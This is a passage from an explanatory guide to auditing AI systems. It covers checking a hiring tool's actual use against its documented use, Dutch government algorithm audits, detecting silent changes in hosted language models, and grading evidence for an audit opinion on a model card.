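| Inside (office and administrative jobs) | 170 | 85% | 79% to 89% |
| Outside (lifeguards, social workers) | 18 | 9% | 6% to 14% |
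| Not covered (office internships) | 12 | 6% | 3% to 10% |

The 18 cases outside the documented population are 9% of the sample. The Wilson interval is about 6% to 14%, or roughly 350 to 830 applicants a year. Counting the internships as outside too would raise the figure to 15%. It is better to report the two groups separately, because the council departed from the documents in the 18 cases, whereas the internships fall into a gap the vendor left in them.

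A sample of this size can easily miss rare uses. If one in 200 of the applications the council runs through Tamarind is used to decide on a promotion, a random sample of 200 has about a 37% chance of containing none of them. The auditor should also search the logs for unusual accounts, job codes and hours. Any uses found this way belong in the report but not in the percentage, because they weren't sampled at random.

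The 18 cases show that the council uses Tamarind on lifeguards and social workers, but they are far too few to show how well it works on them. Experienced recruiters would perhaps invite five of the 18 candidates. If Tamarind marks three of those five "proceed", the interval for its sensitivity runs from 23% to 88%. A useful test would take the whole year's applications for these jobs, about 540. If recruiters would invite 15% of them, as in the vendor's test, that gives 81 good candidates. If Tamarind accepted 57 of the 81, its sensitivity would be about 70%, with an interval of 60% to 79%. That is well below the 90% the vendor promised for office jobs, and the council would have good reason to stop using Tamarind for these jobs.

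Sometimes the tool will work well on the new group, and that result may justify asking the vendor to extend the documented use. Until somebody tests it, though, the operator is guessing, as the Dutch probation service was when it first considered applying OxRec to suspects awaiting trial.

### What the logs miss

Logs record only what happens inside the system. If a manager copies Tamarind's scores into a spreadsheet and uses it a year later to decide whom to promote, the logs show only an export. Logs also tend to identify accounts rather than people, so an untrained temp who borrows a recruiter's password will appear as the recruiter.

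People who dropped out of the process are harder still to find. *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the Algemene Rekenkamer's audit of Dutch government algorithms, checked whether any citizens were accidentally lost during processing. It found that organisations did not always compare what went into an algorithm with what came out. They often relied on error messages and took the absence of any as proof that everything worked. For Tamarind, the auditor can compare the number of applications received through the upload page with the number of decisions the council sent out. If there were 6,000 applications and 5,940 decisions, the other 60 applications need to be traced.

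Log retention also limits which cases an auditor can check. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A council that keeps them for exactly six months could delete the logs of its summer cases before a spring audit.

### Whether human review is real

Many intended-use statements depend on a person checking the output. Logs that show a recruiter opening or confirming a case don't prove that she read it.

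Arithmetic can settle some cases. A recruiter who has to confirm 300 rejections in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each, with no breaks, which is enough to read a three-sentence summary but rarely a CV and a covering letter. The auditor should also check whether disagreeing with the system takes more effort than agreeing. If a recruiter can accept a score with one click but needs a written reason and a manager's approval to override it, recruiters will accept most scores.

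The override rate is easy to calculate, but it doesn't show what people would have decided without the score. The 78% agreement between probation officers and OxRec has the same limitation. Two experiments provide clearer evidence.

In the first, the auditor writes 40 applications from invented candidates who are plainly qualified, arranges for the system to give them low scores, and mixes them into the queue with management's permission. If recruiters advance 36 of the 40 despite their scores, the review works, at least for obvious mistakes. If they advance only four, the review catches between 4% and 23% of such mistakes, and the human review described in the model card is a formality. The test doesn't harm real applicants, but it takes up some of the recruiters' time.

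The second experiment measures how much the score influences people. For a month, the software hides the score in a randomly chosen half of cases. Suppose recruiters invite 25% of low-scoring applicants when they can't see the score and 6% when they can. Seeing the score would then be changing the outcome in many cases that the documents leave to a person's judgment. Finding out whether the recruiters or the score were right would take a separate test.

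### Nine Dutch government algorithms

In May 2022 the Dutch national audit office published the results of checking nine algorithms that public bodies were using. As the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports, three met all the basic requirements and six did not. (*Algoritmes getoetst* is the full report in Dutch, and Algemene Rekenkamer is the court's Dutch name.)

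The three that passed were all technically simple. One helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive, one matches traffic fines to the owners of number plates, and one sends municipalities signals for checking welfare payments. The court had chosen algorithms with a large impact and a high risk of irresponsible use, so the pass rate of three out of nine is not an estimate for the government as a whole.

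An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on even one important element of the court's framework, so the result does not mean that officials were misusing the other six. Three of them, which handled rent benefit, state pensions and support for businesses during the pandemic, failed mainly on IT management, because the organisations could not show that only the right employees could access or change the algorithm. That is a serious weakness, but it is a different finding from use outside the stated purpose.

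The Algemene Rekenkamer found that most organisations had set a clear goal for their algorithm, but that there was too little periodic measurement of whether it still met that goal. The clearest example is the software that judges the quality of passport photos. The agency responsible had outsourced the software's development and maintenance under a contract with no clear agreements about the algorithm. The agency therefore did not know which variables the software used and could not check whether it still served its purpose. It also had no way of noticing if the software rejected photos of people of some nationalities more often.

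The police had collected more data for a crime forecasting system than their purpose required, including nationality, which they never used in the calculations. An auditor who read only the code would have missed this mismatch between the purpose and the data collection.

For the business support scheme, the court studied the human role by interviewing staff and reading process documents. The algorithm approved low-risk applications by itself, and firms received their money within five days. It sent applications it rated high-risk to an official, with advice on what to look at, and the official examined the whole application. The algorithm never rejected an application, so a statement that a person makes every rejection would have been true, even though many approvals involved no person. The court also found that the agency had not analysed the differences between what firms applied for and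 what they received, so nobody knew whether the scheme was approving and rejecting the right applications.

The government asked its own experts whether the six algorithms could stay in use during repairs, and they judged the risks sufficiently under control for the time being. Some of the organisations disputed the findings. In a news release, the Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

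### Later Dutch audits

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 organisations to list their AI systems. They named 433, of which 167 were experimental. For more than half of the systems, the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. Only 5% of the systems were in the public Algorithm Register, so an outsider would usually have found no statement of intended use.

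In 2026 the Algemene Rekenkamer compared a written procedure with police practice. Cameras along main roads read the number plates of passing vehicles, and a program called iTrechter looks for patterns that match profiles of criminal behaviour. According to *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, the court's annual audit of the justice ministry, the police must state and justify the purpose of each profile, and a public prosecutor must approve it. No profile may run for more than a year. Officers choose which matches, or "hits", to follow up, and a single hit is not enough for them to use their powers.

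The court checked 48 risks and found that the police had most of the main ones wholly or partly under control. But the police had not always followed their own procedure. For some profiles, they had not adequately explained why the purpose required the data they used. The form for requesting a profile also did not include a question about whether the police were allowed to use the data for that purpose, so unlawful use could have gone unnoticed even if the form was completed correctly. The police had also not carried out the privacy assessment that the law requires.

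The most important gap for an auditor was that the police did not record what hits from the motorway team's profiles led to, so nobody could calculate how many hits officers followed up or how many of those were worthwhile. Even a count of successful stops would need careful interpretation. If officers follow up 50 of 1,000 hits and find something in ten of those, the 20% success rate reflects the officers' judgement as well as the software's performance, and there is no information about the other 950 vehicles.

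The police used the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), the crime-forecasting system from the 2022 audit, from October 2015 until December 2025. According to the Algorithm Register's page *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, it divided a police team's area into squares of 125 by 125 metres and estimated where and when certain crimes were likely. Staff were supposed to combine the forecasts with other information before recommending where to send officers. The justice minister, Van Weel (2026), wrote to parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’* that CAS had helped several teams but that its exact operational value was unclear. The criteria drawn up for it no longer met current standards, and the police decided that the benefits would not justify fixing the shortcomings.

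He added, correctly, that the results of prevention are hard to measure. If officers patrol a flagged square and nobody breaks in, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have worked. The police had ten years to test this by sending extra patrols to only some of the flagged squares, chosen at random.

The two documents also differ on the inputs. The register lists the number of known suspects living near each square. The minister's answer mentions crime reports and, until 2022, neighbourhood statistics, but no suspects. One description may be less complete, and an auditor would ask the police which one matched the code.

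### Models with almost unlimited uses

This method is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model. If a developer describes its chatbot as an assistant for writing, coding, research and everyday questions, almost anything a person could type falls inside the intended use. An auditor sorting 200 conversations would probably put nearly all of them in the first row of the table.

Developers are usually more specific about what they forbid. Their usage policies list prohibited uses, such as making weapons or stalking people. These policies are rules for customers, so a customer who breaks one doesn't make the developer's documents false. The developer makes a testable claim when it adds that its system refuses such requests, or that its staff detect and ban the people who make them. An auditor can test refusals from outside, but needs the developer's records to check the bans.

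The organisation that uses the model often supplies the missing detail. If the council lets staff draft letters to residents with a chatbot but forbids them to enter medical information, the auditor can fill in all six rows from the council's policy and sample the logs as before. Unofficial use is harder to check. The court's 2024 inventory left out employees who use tools such as ChatGPT on their own initiative, according to the NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems; risks often unclear* (2024). To find that use, an auditor can run an anonymous survey and check the council's network records for visits to chatbot sites, though both will miss a recruiter who pastes a CV into an app on her own phone.

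### Auditing the deployment or the developer

One response to such open-ended models is to audit each deployment. Galdon Clavell argues that an audit of any AI system should examine it where it is running, with the data it processes there and the people it affects. The argument is strong for general-purpose models, because what counts as an error depends on the task. Inventing a plausible qualification may be fine when a chatbot is writing fiction, but it is an error when the chatbot is summarising a CV.

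Checking actual use is difficult because there are so many deployments. According to the *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025), the Dutch court was examining three algorithms a year in its annual audits. At that rate, it would need 144 years to examine the 433 systems on its list, which belong to only 70 organisations in one country.

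The alternative is to hold the developer to its usage policy and public promises, which apply to every customer. Suppose a state attorney general sues a chatbot developer for advertising its product as safe for children, alleging that the chatbot gave some children dangerous medical advice. The developer replies that its protections for children are the best in the industry.

The allegation and the reply could both be true, since a company can protect children better than its competitors and still overstate how safe they are. Whether it overstated their safety depends on exactly what it promised. If the company had promised that a certain kind of harm would never happen, one authenticated conversation showing such harm would contradict it. If it had promised only that such harm was rare, the attorney general would need to know how often it occurs across all children's conversations, and most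 of that evidence would be on the company's servers. If it had promised only that the chatbot was "safe", a court would first have to decide what a reasonable parent would understand by that.

A developer's promises cover only what it chose to talk about, so an audit based on them would do little for an applicant whom the council rejected because of a bad summary. Where a council or hospital decides how to use the model, the audit should start with that organisation, because it sets the task and holds the logs. If a developer offers a chatbot directly to the public, it is also the operator, and its promises are often the most specific statement of intended use an auditor will find.

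## How long a finding holds when the system changes

An audit of Tamarind describes the system as it was while the auditor tested it. If the vendor retrains the scoring model a month later, the council can no longer assume that Tamarind accepts 90% of good candidates. The finding could also go out of date even if the software stays the same, for example if applicants start writing their letters with chatbots.

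### What can change after an audit

| What changes | Example | Does Tamarind's version number show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The vendor retrains the scoring model | Usually |
| Instructions | The vendor rewrites the prompt for the summaries | Only if the vendor counts prompts as part of the version |
| Filters | The vendor starts removing health information from summaries | Only if the vendor counts filters as part of the version |
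| Settings | The council raises the threshold from 60 to 70 | No |
| Connected tools and data | The file converter gets an update | Rarely |
| An upstream supplier's model | The supplier replaces the language model or moves it to different chips | Only if the supplier tells the vendor, and the vendor issues a new version |
| People affected | More applicants write in a second language | No |
| Users' habits | Recruiters stop opening the CVs | No |

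The last two rows can cause drift, a change in performance over time, even if every file on the server stays the same.

An auditor comparing version numbers would have missed several incidents in 2025 in which deployed systems changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions on three occasions that year. Two incidents were attributed to rogue employees and one to a bad update. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made its Claude models give worse answers the same year. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

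Many suppliers let customers choose a dated version of a model, which should stay the same. Tamarind's vendor should use one if it can, but suppliers eventually retire old versions. A change log is more informative than a version number. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose that system cards include a running record of the safety flaws a developer has fixed, each with its own identifier, as software companies already do for security holes. An auditor could use such a record to see which earlier findings to recheck.

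### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known dispute over a changing model dates from 2023, when researchers at Stanford and Berkeley gave the same questions to the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. In the first version of their paper, they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March model was right 97.6% of the time and the June model 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much less capable.

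All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that answered "yes" every time would have scored 100%. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers with no factor below 30. The March model called almost all the numbers in both sets prime and the June model called almost all of them composite, so neither was really checking for factors. The critics concluded that OpenAI's later training had changed the model's behaviour, but that the original paper had not shown a loss of capability.

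The researchers then added 500 composite numbers of their own. In the revised paper, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, reported that accuracy had fallen from 84.0% to 51.1%. Combining the two versions of the paper gives a fuller picture:

| | Primes right | Composites right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 97.6% | About 70% | 84.0% |
| June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

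The 70% is an inference from the other two figures in its row. It seems to conflict with the critics' result, probably because the revised test included easy composites. About two thirds of the composite numbers in the test's range end in an even digit or a 5, and the March model could identify those as composite. It probably answered "prime" for most of the rest.

The June model had also stopped following the prompt's instruction to reason step by step, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. When Chen and colleagues left that instruction out, the March model scored 59.6% and the June model 51.0%. This gap was much smaller, so most of the fall came from how the model responded to that one instruction.

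The first test couldn't distinguish a lost ability from a changed habit, as the critics said. Either way, a customer whose product relied on that instruction would have received far worse answers in June, and AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that such changes can break working products. For an auditor, a changed habit is enough to make a claim about what the system does with a given prompt false. If the claim is about what the model *can* do, the auditor needs to try other prompts before concluding that the ability has gone.

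An auditor could easily make the same mistake with Tamarind by monitoring it with 400 applications that recruiters would all invite to interview. An update that added 20 points to every score would raise the share accepted to nearly 100%, and the monitor would show an improvement even though recruiters would have to read through unsuitable applications. The test set should also include unsuitable candidates and difficult cases, and the auditor should report results for suitable and unsuitable candidates separately. The auditor should also compare the results with those of a program that gives everyone the same answer.

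Changes in output format can also mislead. The first version of the paper also reported that GPT-4 had become worse at writing code, but it counted only answers that ran exactly as written. According to AI as Normal Technology, the June model had started adding ordinary text around its code, and nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

### Watching a hosted model for silent changes

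OpenAI labelled its March and June models separately. A change is harder to notice when the label stays the same. The identity tests described earlier compare a service with a trusted copy of the documented model. For monitoring, the auditor can instead compare the service's current answers with its past ones, which requires no trusted copy, but running those tests every hour would be expensive.

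Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way that uses log probabilities, numbers that show how likely the model considered each possible next token. Their method has four steps:

1. Send the service a single letter, "x", every hour and ask for one token in reply.
2. Record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, which some services supply on request.
3. Average each token's values over 24 requests and compare them with the averages from the previous 24.
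4. Raise an alarm if the difference is large in itself and also far outside the service's normal fluctuations.

Retraining usually alters all of a model's parameters, so even a meaningless prompt can reveal that the model has changed. In tests on small open models, this method detected changes as small as one extra training step. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' model equality test.

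The researchers monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The 37 changes are therefore unconfirmed. All but three affected models with public parameters, which customers might expect to be the most stable.

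The method works only if the service supplies log probabilities. Of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for language models, only 23% did. The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the model's answers. It relies on *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

A low temperature makes prompts with two almost equally likely answers extremely sensitive to changes in the model. Suppose a model gives two tokens a 50% chance each, and a small update changes this to 50.5% and 49.5%. At a temperature of 1, an auditor would need tens of thousands of answers to notice the change. At a temperature of 0.01, the split becomes 88% to 12%, and about a dozen answers would usually be enough.

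To find border inputs, the auditor sends random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Later, the auditor sends the kept prompts again and compares the mix of answers. Border inputs were easy to find on most of the 131 services in one trial, and finding them took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services tested. In tests on models that the researchers had altered themselves, the method performed as well as the log-probability approach and cost a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only answers.

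Another approach compares longer samples of writing collected at different times. *You've Changed* (2025) does this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The method can also detect changes caused by hidden instructions in a prompt. The paper suggests that developers share the cost of collecting samples by running community "observatories".

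Like the identity tests, these methods don't show whether the answers got better or worse, so an alarm is only a reason to rerun the performance test. The log-probability method also can't distinguish a new model from new chips, and it can miss a change that affects only the length of answers. For Tamarind, the vendor would have to do the monitoring, because the council sees only finished summaries and can't send prompts directly to the language model.

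### How many cases monitoring takes

The auditor can resubmit the same 300 archived applications to the scoring model every week. If any score differs, something in the software or its settings has changed. This check takes almost no effort, but it can't detect a change in the applicants. To detect that, the auditor needs far more applications than most councils would expect, all of them recent, and recruiters must judge each one without seeing its score.

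Suppose the auditor wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 87%, using the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of cases needed in each period is roughly

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which reflects the 5% level and the 80% chance. Here that is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1131) / 0.0009, or about 1,800 cases before and 1,800 after.

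Only good candidates count towards a test of sensitivity. If 15% of the council's 6,000 applications a year come from good candidates, it sees 900 of them a year, so each period compared would have to last two years to detect a three-point decline. Comparing one month's 75 good candidates with another's would reliably detect only a large fall in sensitivity, to about 73% or below.

Testing every month creates another problem. If nothing has changed, each test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over twelve independent tests, the chance of at least one is

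1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

After a few false alarms, staff will probably stop investigating, and more tests produce more false alarms. Monitoring 189 services every hour at the 5% level would have produced thousands, so Chauvin and colleagues raised an alarm only when a difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. That threshold suits sudden changes but would miss slow drift.

One remedy for slow drift is a running total, known as a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart. Instead of judging each month separately, the auditor adds up small shortfalls. For Tamarind it could work like this:

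1. Count the good candidates Tamarind rejected that month. At 90% sensitivity, the expected number is 7.5 out of 75.
2. Subtract 8.8, which is the expected 7.5 plus an allowance of 1.3 for ordinary variation.
3. Add the result to the running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total passes 10.4.

| Month | Good candidates rejected | Running total |
|---|---|---|
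| 1 | 9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 11 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 11 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 11 | 8.2 |
| 7 | 12 | 11.4 (alarm) |

None of these months would have failed a test at the 5% level by itself. With these settings, the chance of a false alarm in the first year is roughly 5% instead of 46%, and the chart would detect a fall to 87% after about ten months on average.

The chart treats the starting rate of 90% as certain. If the original audit measured 90% on only 400 candidates, the true rate could have been 87% all along, and the alarm would then reflect an error in the original audit, not a change in the system. The chart also takes work, because finding 75 good candidates means judging about 500 applications a month, or around 42 hours at five minutes each.

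### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Few organisations will monitor this closely, so they need a rule for when a finding lapses. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. A new intended purpose also requires a new assessment. The duty applies even if the current user keeps the modified system, according to the Act's text in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*.

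Systems that keep learning in use are an exception. Changes to them are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. If Tamarind's technical file describes a yearly retraining and its limits, the vendor can retrain without repeating the assessment.

The rule works well for a redesign or a new purpose. It also covers changes made by others. A deployer or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system may take on the provider's duties, as datalawgy notes in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

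But somebody has to notice the change and admit that it is substantial. The provider of a hiring tool makes that judgement about its own product, and it has a reason to call a change minor because a reassessment takes time and money. It may not know that its supplier has replaced the language model. A series of small updates, each harmless alone, could also add up to a large change without triggering a reassessment. Drift in the applicants or in recruiters' habits doesn't trigger one either, because it isn't a modification of the system.

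The boundary is also unclear because the recital refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, while the narrower definition in Article 3 requires that compliance "is affected". The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 don't resolve this, because they deal only with which systems are high-risk and leave compliance duties for later (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, uses a human resources system as one of its test cases for the concept.

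### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, the FDA can approve some changes to medical devices before they happen. A manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* with its device, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance asks for three things:

- a description of each planned change
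- a protocol for making and testing it, including the data, the measures and the pass marks
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training capture ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and later highlighted the manufacturer's use of such a plan for future modifications. In December 2022, Congress added provisions for these plans to the law on medical devices.

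A plan of this kind is unusually useful to an auditor because each update comes with a testable claim. A plan for a sepsis alarm might allow yearly retraining on a hospital's own patients, provided that the new version catches at least 60% of cases in a fresh sample and does no worse for patients over 70. The auditor can ask for the test report on each update and compare the results with these requirements.

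The pass marks for each update have to be set relative to the original version. If a plan lets each update score up to one point worse than the version before it, the system could lose five points over five updates without breaking any rule. Using the same test data every time is also risky, because the developer may gradually tune the model to those cases.

For a change outside the plan, the manufacturer generally has to go through the normal process of working out whether it needs a new application. The plan offers little protection against changes nobody foresaw, such as a new kind of patient or a hospital altering how it records blood tests, unless the plan also requires monitoring. The manufacturer does most of the work at the start, when it has to predict what it will want to change and design a test for each change. This approach works better for a product that improves in predictable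 ways, such as an image reader that gets more training data, than for a chatbot whose supplier changes models every few months.

### Retesting on a fixed schedule

The simplest rule is to retest after a set time, whether or not anyone has reported a change. In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced an offering of this kind, which they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

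One approach combines SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a company's controls, with technical tests of the company's AI agents under a standard called AIUC-1, including quarterly retests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the combination a promising step, though she runs a firm that sells AI assurance. Companies with AIUC-1 certificates include the legal AI firm Harvey, the coding tool Cursor and the accountancy firm KPMG.

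An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months but stays valid only if the system undergoes technical testing at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, another certified company. First certification takes roughly four to ten weeks. After that, the company being certified pays for tests throughout the year, even if its system hasn't changed.

Regular retesting can detect changes that the vendor never announced or didn't know about. But if tests are quarterly, a change at a random moment happens an average of six or seven weeks before the next one. Such changes may be fairly common. The 37 suspected changes in hosted models amount to 0.86 per service per year, but they were concentrated in 29 of the 189 services, so the risk depends heavily on the supplier. If changes occurred at random and at that rate in every service, about one service in five would change in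 any given quarter.

A retest can also miss a decline if its sample is too small. If the auditor tests 100 good candidates each quarter, a comparison between two quarters has only about a one in ten chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 87%. The content of the test matters too. Fin lists data leakage, hallucinations, prompt injection (hidden commands in the text an agent reads) and unsafe use of tools among the risks that AIUC-1 covers for customer service agents. Passing those tests doesn't show whether Tamarind still accepts 90% of good candidates, so the auditor has to repeat the original test to renew that finding.

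### Choosing a rule for each claim

The three rules respond differently to the same events:

| Event | Substantial modification | Change control plan | Quarterly retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor carries out a planned retraining | No new assessment if the original one covered it | The vendor runs the agreed test | Detects a large fall at the next test |
| The supplier silently replaces the language model | May apply, if the vendor finds out | Usually outside the plan | Detects it if the summaries get noticeably worse |
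| The council starts screening lifeguards | May apply as a new purpose | Outside the plan | Detects poor results only if the test includes lifeguards |
| Applicants start using chatbots | Doesn't apply | Covered only if the plan requires monitoring | Detects a large effect if the test uses recent applications |
| Recruiters stop reading CVs | Doesn't apply | Usually outside the plan | Detects it only if the test includes the recruiters |

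No single rule is enough for Tamarind, but the council doesn't need to repeat the whole audit after every change, because each claim depends on particular parts of the system. A new language model puts the finding about accurate summaries in doubt but doesn't affect the scoring model's sensitivity. A new file converter affects both. The system map from the start of the audit shows which claims depend on which parts.

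The auditor can therefore state the conditions under which each finding holds. The finding on sensitivity could hold for office-job applications at a threshold of 60, as long as the hashes of the scoring model and the converter stay the same, for up to a year. The vendor's contract should require it to announce changes to either component, and the weekly resubmission of archived applications would reveal any changes it didn't announce. The finding also needs a time limit because applicants can change without notice. The length of that limit is a matter of judgement, and a shorter one would make sense if applicants' habits were changing quickly.

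The finding that recruiters read every application should probably expire soonest. It depends on their workload and how much they have come to trust the score, and a version history doesn't record either. Repeating the experiment with planted applications twice a year would take the council's recruiters a few hours.

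## Grading the evidence and writing the audit opinion

After the tests, Tamarind's auditor uses the scores, logs, hashes and interview notes to write an audit opinion, so that the council knows which claims in the model card it can rely on. For each claim, the auditor gives a conclusion and the confidence that the evidence allows.

### Four grades

| Grade | When the auditor gives it | Example from Tamarind's card |
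|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A direct test leaves little room for the claim to be false | The hashes of the two versions' scoring models match |
| Contradicted | A direct test leaves little room for the claim to be true | The same application scores 58 on Monday and 63 on Tuesday |
| Supported but not confirmed | The evidence agrees with the claim but is indirect, thin or from the vendor | Contracts and training logs name the same 14 employers |
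| Not testable | The claim is too vague, or the auditor lacked the access to test it | "Tamarind treats all candidates fairly" |

A claim that something always happens is easy to disprove but hard to confirm. One application that gets two different scores disproves the claim that scores never vary, while 300 applications that each get the same score twice only support it.

The source of the evidence matters as much as the amount. The auditor's own tests deserve the most weight, followed by records that the system creates automatically, then documents the vendor wrote for other purposes, such as contracts, and finally anything the vendor wrote for the audit. Three vendor documents that agree may all draw on the same spreadsheet, in which case they count as one piece of evidence.

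Some results fit none of the grades, such as the 350 out of 400 in the scoping example, whose interval straddled the agreed limit. The auditor should call that claim undecided, report the interval and let the council choose whether to pay for more cases. The auditor should also give the reason for each "not testable" grade, because a vendor can fix a vague sentence by rewriting it, but a buyer may want to count a refusal to show the code against the vendor.

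Each grade applies to a particular version, date, setting and level of access. Workado gave its 98% figure without specifying a setting, and OpenAI's 25% figure for o3 came from a different version than the one it released.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants also have to tell readers how sure they are, and they have two standard levels of assurance. *Reasonable assurance*, the level auditors normally work to for companies' annual accounts, is high but not absolute. The accountant gathers enough evidence to bring the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that the accounts are fair in all material respects. "Material" means big enough to change a reader's decisions.

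*Limited assurance* takes less work and leaves a higher risk of error. The work is often mainly asking staff questions and checking that the figures look plausible. The accountant words the conclusion negatively, reporting that nothing came to light to suggest a material error. Half-year accounts often get this kind of review.

Reasonable assurance suits a narrow claim about an AI system. For example, the claim that Tamarind accepts 90% of good candidates at a threshold of 60 has a measurable criterion, and the three-point tolerance serves as the materiality level. Checking OxRec's code against its published formula would also qualify for reasonable assurance.

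Limited assurance is riskier to borrow, because readers can easily mistake "nothing came to light" for a pass. Suppose an auditor reads 40 of Tamarind's summaries and finds no invented qualifications. If 5% of all summaries contained one, a sample of 40 would still include none of them about one time in eight. It is more honest to report that probably fewer than about 7% of summaries contain an invented qualification, a figure a council can compare with the rate it is willing to accept.

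An opinion on Tamarind also needs an expiry date, because the council wants to know how it will perform next year. An opinion on a company's accounts doesn't need one, because it covers a year that has ended and remains true even if the company later does badly.

Neither level of assurance fits a broad safety claim. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise to "verify" or "disprove", and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the danger. An accountant can't give reasonable assurance without criteria to measure against. Cotra thinks outside investigators should first focus on producing new evidence, as scientists do, and consider auditing later.

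### An opinion on Tamarind's card

Here is what the auditor might write. All the results are invented.

1. In June 2026 the auditor tested the model card for Tamarind 2.3 on 2,700 office-job applications that the council had received over the past year.
2. The auditor had the upload page, the council's logs, the vendor's test report and supervised access to the code and scoring model, but not the training data or the language model's parameters.
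3. *Confirmed:* "Tamarind is highly accurate", which the vendor defined in writing as marking "proceed" on 90% of the applications that experienced recruiters would select, at a threshold of 60. It did so for 364 of 400 (91%, interval 88% to 94%, agreed tolerance three points).
4. *Confirmed:* Tamarind agrees with recruiters on 91% of applications. It agreed on 2,457 of 2,700 (interval 90% to 92%, same tolerance).
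5. *Confirmed:* The score does not use age, sex or postcode, and the scoring model is the same as in version 2.2. The auditor read the code and compared hashes. Other inputs may still stand in for these characteristics.
6. *Supported but not confirmed:* The same application always receives the same score. All 300 resubmitted applications did.
7. *Supported but not confirmed:* The vendor trained the model on 120,000 applications to 14 employers. The evidence consists entirely of the vendor's own records.
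8. *Contradicted:* Summaries mention only qualifications that the applicant has stated. Two readers found others in 28 of 400 (7%, interval 5% to 10%).
9. *Contradicted:* A recruiter reviews every application before rejection. According to the logs, nobody opened 310 of the applications that the council rejected.
10. *Not testable:* Tamarind treats all candidates fairly. The vendor did not define fairness.
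11. The opinion does not cover lifeguards, social workers or any other threshold. It lapses on 30 June 2027, or sooner if the scoring model or file converter changes. The council paid for the audit, the auditor chose the tests, and the vendor could correct facts but not remove findings.

Unlike a financial audit opinion, the opinion on this model card gives no overall verdict, because a vendor could use one to advertise that auditors had upheld six of nine claims and leave out the two they contradicted. The problems behind those two claims make each other worse. A recruiter who doesn't open the application has only the summary to go on, and about one summary in 14 contains something the applicant never wrote.

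Line 9 is also a finding about both the vendor, which wrote the sentence, and the council, whose recruiters made it false. If the opinion blamed only the vendor, the council would have no finding to act on.

### What audit reports leave out

Lines 1, 2 and 11 contain no test results, but a reader needs them to judge the rest. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose that every evaluation report include this kind of context. They based a template on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. They then scored 20 reports published between 2023 and 2025 on leading models, using a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive).

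| What auditors should disclose | Average score |
|---|---|
| Limitations of the evaluation | 1.30 |
| What they evaluated: version, components, goal | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it and how to read the scores | 1.15 |
| Justification of their choices | 1.10 |
| Independent review, corrections and clear definitions | 1.10 |
| Who they are: expertise and background | 0.75 |
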